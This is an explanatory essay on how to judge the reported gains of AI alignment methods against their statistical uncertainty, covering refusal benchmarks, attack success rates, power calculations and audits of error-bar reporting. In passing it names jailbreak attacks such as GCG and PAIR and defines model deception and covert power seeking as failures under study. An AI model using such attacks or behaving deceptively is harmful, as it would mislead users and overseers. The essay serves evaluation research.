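# How large the gains from alignment methods are, compared with their uncertainty

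## What a reported gain is and what makes it uncertain

An alignment method is a change to a large language model's training, internal activations, prompt or surrounding filters that is meant to make the model refuse harmful requests, be more honest or do less harm. Researchers who propose a method usually test the model with and without it on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test prompts plus a rule for scoring the answers. They report the difference between the two scores, called the effect size. How strongly the effect size supports the method depends on how much the score could have changed by chance if the researchers had picked other prompts, sampled other answers or trained the model a second time.

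Refusal training is the clearest example. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) further trained base models, which have only learned to continue text, on a mixture that contains public safety data. Afterwards the models tended to refuse the most obviously harmful requests. For honesty, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied deception in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They define deception as a model stating something it privately knows to be false when under pressure. AI agents devised training methods to reduce it, and each method had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to change a small model's behaviour. For harmlessness, one of the same study's targets is power seeking, where a model takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need. Other methods leave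 the trained model unchanged and add an instruction to its prompt, or put a filter between the model and the user.

### From answers to a score

HarmBench, a common benchmark for refusal, has 400 harmful requests in its test set. A tester sends each request to the model, either unchanged or inside a jailbreak, a wrapper designed to get past the refusal training. A judge, usually a second language model, labels each answer as harmful or harmless. The attack success rate is the share of these prompts whose answers are labeled harmful, so 60 harmful answers to 400 prompts give a rate of 15%. A lower rate is safer. Honesty benchmarks follow the same steps with a different label. Since a model that refused everything would get a perfect attack success rate of zero, careful testers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon.

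The averaging step depends on how many answers are drawn for each request, and that choice can matter more than the method under test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a paper in which a new attack reached 89% on a Llama 2 chat model and an older attack, GCG, reached 31%. For the new attack, the original researchers had drawn 392 answers to each request and picked the most harmful-looking one for the judge. For GCG, they had drawn only one. A request with a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer on each try has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 tries. Because the two rates were counted differently, the 58-point difference between them is not a useful effect size.

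### One result in four currencies

Suppose that a method lowers attack success from 4% to 2%. In percentage points the gain is 2. As a relative reduction it is 50%, a halving. Chen and colleagues use a third measure, headroom closed, which is the share of the distance from the untreated model's score to a perfect score that the method covers:

headroom closed = (new score − baseline score) / (perfect score − baseline score)

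Measured as the share of safe answers, the model's score rose from 96% to 98%. A perfect score is 100%, so the method closed 2 of the remaining 4 points, or 50% of the headroom. A fourth measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the treated model's answer to the other model's, with 50% meaning no difference. If the judge considers only whether an answer is harmful and a tie counts as half a win, the same result is a win rate of 51%. If the tester excludes ties and no answer got worse, the win rate is 100%.

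| Way of stating the gain | Attack success from 4% to 2% | Attack success from 40% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 2 | 20 |
| Relative reduction | 50% | 50% |
| Headroom closed | 50% | 50% |
| Win rate, ties as half a win | 51% | 60% |

Relative reduction and headroom closed are equal here because a perfect model has a failure rate of zero. Relative change and headroom closed differ for scores where higher is better. For example, an honesty score that rises from 60% to 70% has increased by a sixth and closed a quarter of the headroom.

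None of the four is wrong. A company that serves millions of users benefits from halving harmful answers, whatever the starting point. But on 400 prompts, the first column of the table represents a drop from 16 harmful answers to 8, and the second a drop from 160 to 80. A reader who sees only "50% of headroom closed" cannot tell which drop occurred, and chance could much more easily explain the first.

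### Better than nothing, or better than the best rival

The size of a gain also depends on what the method is compared with. A gain over the untreated model shows that the method has an effect, but a paper's new claim is usually that its method improves on the best existing one. Developers who already train their models to refuse would gain only the difference between the new method and their current one by switching, rather than the full gain over an untreated model.

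A new defence's gain can be much larger when measured against an untreated model than against an established defence. Suppose the attack success rate is 60% for an untreated model, 15% with an established defence and 12% with a new one. The new defence's gain is 48 percentage points over the untreated model and 3 over the established defence, and either figure would be accurate in an abstract.

Chen and colleagues compare their methods separately with the untreated model and with rival methods, and the first comparison is much firmer. The leading methods that their agents found beat the untreated model on all ten alignment failures, on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The rival methods were ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But some of the rivals were weak, since human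 ideas scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities on only four of the seven failures. The humans also had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the figure upwards, and they do not treat the contest as a direct comparison.

Comparisons between rival alignment methods often lack a statistical test, even though they need one more than comparisons with an untreated model do. Miller (2024) writes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that developers usually print the highest score in bold without necessarily checking whether its lead is statistically significant.

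### Where random error enters

Random error is the part of a result that would change if someone repeated the whole study in the same way. The most familiar source is the choice of prompts. A benchmark is a sample of the requests that its makers might have written, and another sample would have been a little easier or harder. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example: model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, and model B gets 52. Even if both models always give the same answer to the same question, the number of right answers has a standard deviation of 5 from one draw of questions to the next, so a lead of 2 is very little evidence that B is better. According to Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, common safety benchmarks hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers short of computing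 power have cut them to as few as 40.

Whether a benchmark score has sampling error depends on what it is meant to measure. A 2026 publication from NIST, the US standards institute, allows for two readings. As the trade outlet Executive Gov summarises them, benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a wider population of similar ones. The score has no sampling error as a measure of benchmark accuracy, but it does as an estimate of generalized accuracy. A claim that a method makes models safer is about the wider population, so sampling error applies to it.

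Similar prompts provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Chang and colleagues used a version of HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks in which 1,212 prompts combine 300 requests with 91 templates, so a template that jailbreaks a model in one prompt may do so in a dozen. Miller calls such groups of related prompts clusters. On a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions about each passage, he found that accounting for clusters tripled the standard error.

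The next source of uncertainty is randomness in the model's answers. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt on one try and comply on the next. Averaging several answers to each prompt shrinks this part of the error, but not the part due to the prompts. Miller works out an idealised case in which the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. With one answer per question, two thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error) comes from randomness in the answers, and drawing four answers per question halves the total variance. Chang and colleagues drew 20 answers per prompt. Many safety researchers instead make the model always pick its most probable word, which removes the randomness but can miss harmful behaviour. Beyer and colleagues cite work in which models that looked robust under this setting still gave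 harmful answers a significant fraction of the time under normal sampling.

If the test involves an attack, the result also depends on random choices made during the attack. GCG searches for a string of characters to append to the request, swapping characters in and out over hundreds of steps. Another attack, PAIR, uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. Rerunning either attack with a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices, can produce a different string or rewrite, which may work where the last one failed.

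The judge also adds uncertainty, because a model that labels the same answer twice does not always give the same label. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), nearly half of the variance in single scores was noise of this kind. The last source is the training of the model itself, which involves random choices such as the order of the examples. The same method applied twice to the same base model therefore gives two slightly different models. A researcher who trains once and tests once has measured only one of them, but attributes the result to the method.

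### The standard error and the effect-to-error ratio

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the value that endless repetition would give. For a share p measured on n prompts, with one answer each, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 15% failure rate on 400 prompts has a standard error of √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) = 0.0179, or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the measured rate, here from 11.5% to 18.5%. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, halving it takes four times as many prompts.

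This formula includes the luck of which prompts were chosen and which answers were sampled, along with any randomness in the attack or judge that affects each prompt separately. It leaves out whatever all the prompts share, including the training seed, the choice of judge, and the wording of the judge's instructions. Adding prompts does not reduce the uncertainty from these shared factors. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated that standard errors that ignore choices such as the judge and its instructions were 53% to 70% too small in his applications. The formula also works poorly when the observed failure rate is close to 0% or 100%. A model that fails on none of 100 prompts gets a standard error of exactly zero, even though 100 prompts can't show that it never fails. Bowyer and colleagues (2025), in *Position: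 Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, recommend other kinds of interval for small benchmarks. Safety benchmarks are often small, and the failure rates on them are often close to zero.

A gain is a difference between two scores, and each brings its own error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which for two models near 15% on 400 prompts is about 2.5 points. Dividing the gain by this number gives the effect-to-error ratio, which statisticians call the z-score. It puts gains in refusal, honesty and harmlessness on one scale, whatever the benchmark. If a method in truth did nothing, random error alone would push the ratio beyond 1.96 in one direction or the other only 5% of the time. (A true gain of exactly that size would pass the line only about half the time, so a failure to pass it does not prove that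 a method is useless.)

On 400 prompts, a fall from 40% to 20% is 6.3 times its standard error, while a fall from 4% to 2%, which is also 50% of the headroom, is only 1.7 times its standard error. For the defence with two possible gains, the 48-point gain over the untreated model is 16 times its standard error, and the 3-point gain over the best rival is 1.2 times its standard error. The gain over the rival is one-sixteenth the size of the other, but its standard error is nearly as large, which is the main reason to expect problems with claims of novelty in particular.

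Beyer and colleagues did this calculation for a well-known 2024 claim by OpenAI researchers, that reasoning models such as o1 give both fewer harmful answers and fewer needless refusals than the best existing models. From a published figure, they estimated that o1 handled 274 of 313 harmful requests correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 247, a gap of 8.6 points, or 2.9 standard errors. On 250 harmless prompts the counts were 232 and 222, a gap of 4 points, or 1.55 standard errors. The public benchmarks therefore supported the claim about harmful answers but not the one about needless refusals, although Beyer and colleagues add that larger internal tests in the OpenAI paper supported both. The calculation by Beyer and colleagues is a little strict, because it treats the two models as if they had answered different prompts. A paired comparison, made prompt by prompt, usually has a smaller standard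 error.

### Errors that no error bar shows

Systematic error pushes the score the same way every time, so running more tests neither reveals nor removes it. The classic example in safety work is a weak attack. The R2D2 defence trained a model against the GCG attack. Beyer and colleagues note that it resists attacks similar to GCG fairly well but remains vulnerable to PAIR, which works differently. Testing R2D2 a thousand times with GCG alone could therefore give a narrow error bar around a figure that overstates how well the defence works. Attacks can also be weak by accident. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against a Llama 2 model, it succeeded on 91% of the requests with correct handling of one invisible whitespace character and on 63% without it. A defence that happened to trigger the same bug would appear to lower the attack's success rate by 28 points.

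A biased judge does similar damage. Let α be the true attack success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The expected score is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each but makes different kinds of mistakes. On one system, the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers and flags 30% of the harmless ones, which gives a score of 60%. On the other, it catches 76% and flags 16%, which gives 46%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from judge error. With 400 prompts, it would have an effect-to-error ratio of 4, which is clearly significant. Using more prompts, the usual remedy for noise, would make this false gap look more certain, since the ratio would rise to almost 13 with 4,000 prompts.

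Alignment methods can make an automated judge less accurate, because they change how a model writes and the judge may never have seen answers in the new style. In the comparison of o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on harmful requests, the ratio of 2.9 came from an automated judge. With human labels, the two models scored 92% and 90%, and the ratio dropped to 0.87.

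## The smallest gain that common benchmarks can detect

A true gain of exactly 1.96 standard errors reaches statistical significance only about half the time, so a dependable test needs a larger gain or a larger benchmark. The probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size is called its power. Statisticians usually aim for 80% power, and the smallest true difference that a test detects with that probability is its minimum detectable effect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to benchmarks for language software, in a field that had largely ignored it. Miller (2024) recommended the same planning for tests of large language models and gave formulas for comparing two models that answer the same questions.

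### Deriving the minimum detectable effect

Suppose that a method truly lowers a model's failure rate from p₁ to p₂, and that researchers test the model with and without it on n prompts each. If they repeated the study many times with new prompts, the measured gain would scatter around the true gain with a standard deviation of one standard error. To be significant at the two-sided 5% level, a measured gain must exceed 1.96 standard errors. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. The true gain therefore has to lie 0.84 standard errors above the significance line, which makes 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors in all:

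minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

The next table applies the formula to six common benchmarks. Each calculated figure is the smallest fall in the failure rate, in percentage points, that a two-sided test detects with 80% power when each model gives one answer per prompt. JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT, HarmBench and AdvBench contain harmful requests. The count for XSTest covers only its 250 harmless prompts, so a failure there is an over-refusal. The original release of TruthfulQA had 817 questions about things people commonly get wrong, and a failure there is a false answer.

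| Benchmark | Prompts | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 19.1 | 8.9 | none |
| XSTest | 250 | 12.3 | 6.3 | none |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 11.1 | 5.7 | none |
| HarmBench | 400 | 9.8 | 5.2 | none |
| AdvBench | 520 | 8.6 | 4.6 | none |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.9 | 3.8 | 1.0 |

"None" means that even a fall to zero would have less than an 80% chance of reaching significance. From a starting failure rate of 10%, HarmBench can detect a fall to just under 5%, while JailbreakBench can detect only a fall to about 1% or lower.

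The 48-point gain over an untreated model in the earlier example is larger than every figure in the table. The 3-point gain over the best rival, from 15% to 12%, is smaller than every figure for a starting rate of 50% or 10%. With 400 prompts, a true gain of that size has about a 24% chance of reaching significance. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 2,030 prompts.

Low power also inflates the measured gains that reach significance. The standard error in the 3-point example is 2.4 points, so a measured gain has to exceed 4.7 points to be significant. Every significant improvement would therefore overstate the true 3-point gain by more than half. Statisticians call this a Type-M (magnitude) error, and Card and colleagues warn that it can distort a whole literature if only significant findings are published.

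### Power when failures are already rare

Gains are hardest to detect in models that already refuse most harmful requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, simulated this case for eight evaluation suites. She assumed that a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and that an improved version halves this to 0.5%. For each benchmark size, she simulated 8,000 comparisons, drawing the number of harmful answers at random for both models and applying a one-sided test at the 5% level. The improvement was significant in 18.7% of the simulations for HarmBench and 22.6% for AdvBench. Power was lowest for XSTest (14.9%) and highest for SafetyBench (59.3%), which has 2,100 questions. Reaching 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model, nine times the size of HarmBench.

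A one-sided test, which can detect only improvement, is easier to pass. With the two-sided test used in the table, Kaur's requirement rises to 4,670 prompts, and HarmBench's power, calculated with the formula, is about 13%.

At a starting rate of 8%, half of the suites have adequate power to detect a drop to 4%. By the formula, a one-sided test needs about 430 prompts, slightly more than HarmBench has but fewer than AdvBench has. A two-sided test needs about 550, more than either has.

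These results depend on the assumed starting rates, which Kaur calls "defensible rather than authoritative". Few developers have published harm rates for the newest models. The suites also measure different things, since XSTest tests over-refusal and SafetyBench tests knowledge through multiple-choice questions. The only feature of each suite that her power calculation uses is its number of prompts, so her percentages show what a sample of that size can detect at an assumed rate and don't rank the suites by quality.

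Kaur also argues against dismissing safety benchmarks, because a benchmark too small to compare two models can still set an upper limit on one model's failure rate. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of AdvBench's 520 prompts, its true rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. That may be all a developer needs to know before a release. A researcher proposing a new method is claiming a difference between two models, and 520 prompts can be far too few to show one. Both calculations need exact counts, which Kaur says developers seldom disclose.

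### Comparing two models prompt by prompt

All the calculations so far treat the two models as if each had answered its own set of prompts. Researchers usually give both models the same prompts, so one can object that the calculations are too pessimistic. Some prompts are hard for almost any model to handle safely. If a benchmark happens to include many of them, both failure rates go up and the difference between them changes little. A paired comparison takes this into account. In Miller's version, with r for the correlation between the two models' results on the same prompts, the standard error of the difference is

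paired standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

The saving can be large. Suppose that an untreated model fails on 60 of 400 prompts and the treated model on 40, a gain of 5 points. As an unpaired comparison, the standard error is 2.3 points and the gain is about 2.1 standard errors, just past the line. Now suppose that the results prompt by prompt look like this:

| | Treated model fails | Treated model is safe | Total |
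|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model fails | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Untreated model is safe | 10 | 330 | 340 |
| Total | 40 | 360 | 400 |

The method fixed 30 prompts and newly broke 10. McNemar's test, which Card and colleagues describe as the standard one for such data, ignores the 360 prompts on which the models agree. If the method had no effect, each of the 40 changes would be equally likely to be a fix or a break. The number of fixes minus the number of breaks would then have a standard deviation of √40, or 6.3. The actual difference is 20:

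effect-to-error ratio = (fixed − broken) / √(fixed + broken) = 20 / √40 = 3.2

Pairing here is worth as much as making the benchmark 2.2 times larger. The benefit depends entirely on how many failures the two models share. If the models failed independently, they would share about 6 failures. The method would then fix 54 prompts and break 34, and the ratio would be 20 / √88 = 2.1, the same as without pairing. If the method fixed 20 prompts and broke none, the ratio would be 4.5. The failure rates are 15% and 10% in all of these cases, so a paper that reports only those rates does not show which case applies.

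A paired test has a minimum detectable effect of about 2.8 × √(d / n), where d is the share of prompts on which the two models' results differ and n is the number of prompts. With d at 10%, as in the worked case, the smallest gain a paired test can detect on HarmBench is 4.4 points, compared with 6.4 points for an unpaired test from the same 15% baseline.

Pairing the results by prompt could change whether the 3-point gain over a rival defence is significant. On 400 prompts, the rival fails 60 times and the new defence 48 times. This difference is significant if the new defence succeeds on 24 prompts where the rival fails and fails on 12 where the rival succeeds, but not if those counts are 25 and 13. Two defences with different training could easily disagree on more than 36 prompts. Even the identically trained models that Chang and colleagues studied were vulnerable to different jailbreaks.

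Pairing also reduces the number of prompts needed in Kaur's case, but HarmBench and AdvBench are still too small. A model with a 1% failure rate fails on about four HarmBench prompts, and halving the rate leaves two. Even if the method causes no new failures, it must fix at least six prompts for a two-sided test to reach significance at the 5% level. If the method had no effect, six changes would all go in the same direction 3% of the time, and five would do so 6% of the time. When the method fixes one prompt in 200, a researcher needs about 1,600 prompts for an 80% chance of six or more fixes. At best, pairing therefore cuts the requirement by two thirds, from 4,670 prompts to about 1,600, which is still three times the size of AdvBench.

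Card and colleagues accounted for pairing when they examined GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. They used the predictions of ten leading models to estimate how often two strong systems give the same result. On SST-2, which has 1,821 items, the minimum detectable effect was 1.02 points, while papers that claimed a new best score had improved on their baselines by an average of 0.57 points. On MRPC, with 1,725 items, the figures were 1.62 and 0.63. Only the larger test sets could reliably detect gains of the size that papers were claiming. QNLI, for example, has 5,463 items and a minimum detectable effect of 0.55 points, against an average claimed gain of 1.31. SST-2 is a useful comparison for safety work because its best system got only 2.8% of items wrong and it has more than three times as many items as AdvBench.

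### Error bars on small benchmarks and near zero

The formulas for the standard error and the minimum detectable effect rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed. Bowyer and colleagues tested this approximation on small benchmarks. They picked true success rates at random between 0% and 100%, simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions at each rate, and counted how often the usual 95% interval contained the true rate. It did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions and less often with fewer. Intervals for the difference between two models also contained the true difference too rarely, whether or not the comparison was paired.

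That 92.5% is an average over all success rates, and the problem is much worse when the failure rate is near zero. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, it has a 37% chance of passing all of 100 prompts. The usual interval then runs from 0% to 0% and misses the true rate. At this failure rate, the intervals contain the true rate only about 63% of the time with 100 prompts, and about 91% of the time with 400. The formula estimates the error from the observed failure rate, so when a model fails less often than expected by chance, the estimated error is also too small and the interval is too narrow.

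For a single model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which does not shrink to zero width when no failures are observed, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats every possible failure rate as equally likely. After no failures on 100 prompts, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. After one failure, it runs from 0.2% to 5.4%, whereas the usual interval runs from about −1% to 3%, which includes impossible negative rates.

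The choice of statistical method can decide whether a gain counts as significant. Suppose that an untreated model fails on 4 of 400 prompts and the treated model on none. The normal approximation gives an effect-to-error ratio of 2.0, just enough for significance. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance would split four failures this unevenly, gives a p-value of 0.12, above the 0.05 limit. The Bayesian calculation puts the probability that the treated model is safer at 97%, but its 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too cautious on small samples and prefer the Bayesian interval, but the gain is not significant by either method. In the table of six benchmarks, the figures for a 1% starting failure rate are therefore much rougher than the others.

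### Diminishing returns from larger benchmarks

Adding prompts lets a benchmark detect smaller gains, but halving HarmBench's minimum detectable effect at a 50% baseline, from 9.8 to 4.9 percentage points, would require about 1,600 prompts instead of 400.

Drawing several answers to each prompt is cheaper, and it halved the variance in Miller's idealised case. Making the model always pick its most probable word does not give the same reduction. For true-or-false questions in the same case, Miller calculates that this setting triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance with a single random answer per question. The researcher therefore gains no precision and can no longer gain any by drawing more answers.

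If the new prompts resemble the old ones, the loss of precision can be large. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small mathematics model on sets of 100 school problems built from templates. The standard deviation of the score across sets was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The ordinary formula, which assumes the problems are unrelated, gave confidence intervals of about the same width in both cases. With 10 templates, its 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

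Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. ρ was about 0.74 for Qiu's mathematics templates but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project, so the loss of information depends heavily on the kind of group. Kaur calculates that a benchmark with 25 prompts per group and a ρ of just 0.1 is as informative as a benchmark of unrelated prompts 29% its size. The version of HarmBench with 1,212 human-written jailbreaks has about 13 prompts per template. It would be as informative as about 540 unrelated prompts if ρ were 0.1, and about 120 if ρ were 0.74, as it was for Qiu's templates.

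Grouping can also undo the benefit of pairing. In the example with 30 fixed and 10 broken prompts, suppose the 40 prompts came from only four jailbreak templates, ten from each, and the method fixed every prompt from three templates and broke every prompt from the fourth. Counting by template gives a ratio of (3 − 1) / √4 = 1.0 instead of 3.2, so the gain could easily be noise.

Adding prompts does not reduce noise that all the prompts share. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured one kind of shared noise, which is how much a benchmark score changes between the last few saved copies of a model from its training. They divided the spread of scores among different models by this noise to get a signal-to-noise ratio, then recalculated it for random subsets of six benchmarks. The ratio improved on all six as questions were added up to about 1,000, but some gained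 little beyond that. AutoBencher, a set of about 33,000 questions written by a language model, reached a turning point at around 2,000, and its full set was noisier than 300 questions from ARC Easy, a science benchmark. The quality of the questions also mattered. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 16 subjects with the best ratios ranked models more reliably than the full set did.

These benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics and programming, so the turning points may be different for refusal or honesty. Heineman and colleagues measured noise within a single training run, although in their models it correlated strongly with the noise from retraining with a new seed. Enlarging the six benchmarks in the table may still help, because they all have fewer than 1,000 prompts, and every benchmark that Heineman and colleagues subsampled still improved with more prompts in that range. But if retraining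 alone makes the difference between two models vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, a study that trains each model once cannot have a minimum detectable effect below 2.8 × 2 = 5.6 points, however many prompts it uses.

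## How often papers report error bars and repeated runs

A reader can compare a gain with its standard error only if the paper reports that error or gives the counts needed to calculate it. Several research teams have counted how many papers do so. They mostly sampled papers that introduce benchmarks, or machine learning papers in general, so their results apply only indirectly to alignment methods.

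### Papers that introduce benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduce a benchmark for language models or substantially change an existing one. They started from 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model then narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and excluded 77.

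For each paper, a reviewer recorded the statistical methods used to combine and compare scores. A second reviewer sorted these notes into a short list of categories, and the first checked the sorting. Only 16.0% of the papers, about 71, used an uncertainty estimate or a statistical test. This figure may overstate how well papers report uncertainty, because the category does not require the estimate to cover the most important source of error. A standard deviation over a few repeated runs would presumably count.

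The standard error of a 16% share among 445 papers is 1.7 percentage points. Disagreement between reviewers is probably a larger source of error. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 over 30 questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means agreeing on about 76% of papers. The true share could therefore be several points away from 16%, but most of these papers very likely did not report uncertainty.

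These figures come from benchmark papers, so they don't measure how papers that propose alignment methods report their results. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks, or about 36, concern alignment, and the 16% that report uncertainty is a figure for all topics. If alignment benchmarks were typical, about six of the 36 papers would report uncertainty, but chance could have made it anywhere from two to ten. Method papers also need statistical tests more, because their claims depend on one score being better than another, while a benchmark paper mainly contributes a set of prompts and uses the scores of existing models mostly to show that the benchmark works. The sample ends in 2024, the year Miller published his guide to error bars, so it can't show any improvement since then.

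Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark papers state their sample size, justify their statistical power and give uncertainty estimates for all main scores. They accept that confidence intervals may sometimes take too much computation. That is a fair reason not to retrain a large model several times, but researchers should still report the error due to the choice of prompts, which they can calculate from the number of failures and the number of prompts without running more tests.

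### Whether readers can do the calculation themselves

A missing error bar matters less if the paper gives the counts, because readers can then calculate the error bar themselves. To check whether AI developers publish such counts, Kaur reviewed nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had released about their models, from the GPT-4 technical report of 2023 to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 of May 2025. Across all nine, she found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of harmful cases and tests. None of the documents reported how strongly results on related prompts were correlated, which readers need to know to correct for groups of similar prompts.

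Kaur calls this review preliminary and plans a separate, fuller audit. The nine documents cover no models released since May 2025. They are also weak evidence about research papers, because they describe finished products, whose developers may have commercial reasons to withhold details.

Even exact counts can be ambiguous. In its 2023 report on Claude 2, Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts and found a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases. Counted per prompt, the failure rate is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful answers. If one harmful answer out of five was enough to count a prompt as a failure, the total could be between 4 and 20, and the rate per answer between 0.24% and 1.2%. Users receive answers one at a time, so a claim about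 safety in normal use needs the rate per answer.

Kaur proposes a reporting template that would include the exact counts, the unit counted (such as prompts or whole attack campaigns), the number of answers per prompt, the correlation within groups of prompts, and a minimum detectable effect fixed in advance. Kaur says developers already have the data to fill it in.

If a paper gives no counts, a reader can try to rerun the test. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, examined how easy that is for 31 safety benchmarks published between November 2022 and November 2024. Twelve test resistance to jailbreaks, 13 test for hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), and 6 test for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Two researchers independently tried to run each available code repository, with a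 limit of four hours. Only 39% of the benchmarks ran without modification, and only 16% had flawless installation instructions. Chu and colleagues warn that different teams may repair broken code in different ways and so get different scores. An ordinary error bar would not include that variation.

Chu and colleagues used eight automated measures of code quality and maintenance and five manual checks for features such as installation guides and ethical warnings, none of which covered error bars, seeds or significance tests. They also collected 382 other papers on the same three topics for comparison. Of these, 44% had an official public code repository, compared with 87% of the benchmark papers. Without that code, an outsider who wanted to calculate a missing error bar would have to rebuild the experiment from the paper's description.

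A search found no audit of papers that propose alignment methods, so how often they report error bars or repeated runs is unknown. The 16% for benchmark papers can't be used as an estimate. The share could be higher among method papers, because their authors have a comparison to defend and reviewers may ask for a test, or lower, because repeating a method often means paying for more training. A random sample of about 100 method papers would be enough to estimate the share to within 10 points, and the 382 papers might be a good place to start looking. The coders would have to record separately whether each error bar covers variation in the prompts, the answers and the training run, since a single yes-or-no question would not distinguish them.

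### Two earlier audits of machine learning papers

Machine learning researchers were debating how papers report error bars and repeated runs before large language models became common. In 2019, NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, required authors to fill in a reproducibility checklist. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*. The conference received 6,743 submissions, and authors could answer each item "yes", "no" or "not applicable". In 87% of submissions, they answered that they had clearly defined the measure or statistics they used, but in 36% they answered that error bars were not applicable.

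Some of those papers had no experiments, but theory was the main subject of only 9% of submissions. Even if every theory paper gave this answer, more than a quarter of all submissions had a different main subject and still treated error bars as irrelevant. The answers are also self-reported, and Pineau and colleagues leave open how accurate they are. The answers about code suggest some caution. About 40% of authors said they had supplied code, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those papers, though some reviewers may have missed the code.

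In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) checked how language researchers use training seeds. He searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, for articles containing both "random seed" and "neural network". Of the 100 results, 85 were suitable articles, published between 2015 and 2021. He read each one, sorted it by its main use of seeds and judged that use risky in 48 of them.

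In 24 of the 48 papers, the researchers used a single fixed seed, so readers could not see how much the result depended on it. In the other 24, the researchers trained each model with several seeds and compared the scores, as some earlier guides had recommended. Bethard objects that the seed is only one of many training settings, so varying it alone shows a small and biased part of what a type of model can do. To compare the best models that two approaches can produce, he would tune the seed like any other setting and then estimate the remaining uncertainty by resampling the test set.

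Bethard's advice is better suited to competing for the highest score than to supporting a claim about an alignment method. A developer who adopts a method and trains once will get a typical result, and the best of ten seeds may be better than that. Twenty-four papers (28%) used a single fixed seed, which is the more relevant figure for whether papers repeated their training. Bethard notes that this is probably an underestimate, because his search skipped papers that never mention a seed, and those papers likely used only one.

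### What a "yes" on the current checklist means

The current NeurIPS checklist makes it harder for researchers to avoid the question about error bars. They can now answer "not applicable" only if their paper has no experiments. To answer "yes", they must give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments behind their main claims. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026), a study of how further training weakens a model's alignment, reproduces the checklist's wording.

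Under the guidelines, researchers should also state what kind of variation the error bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. Bars of one standard deviation are acceptable if the paper labels them as such. Researchers should avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates, which the usual formula can give when failures are rare.

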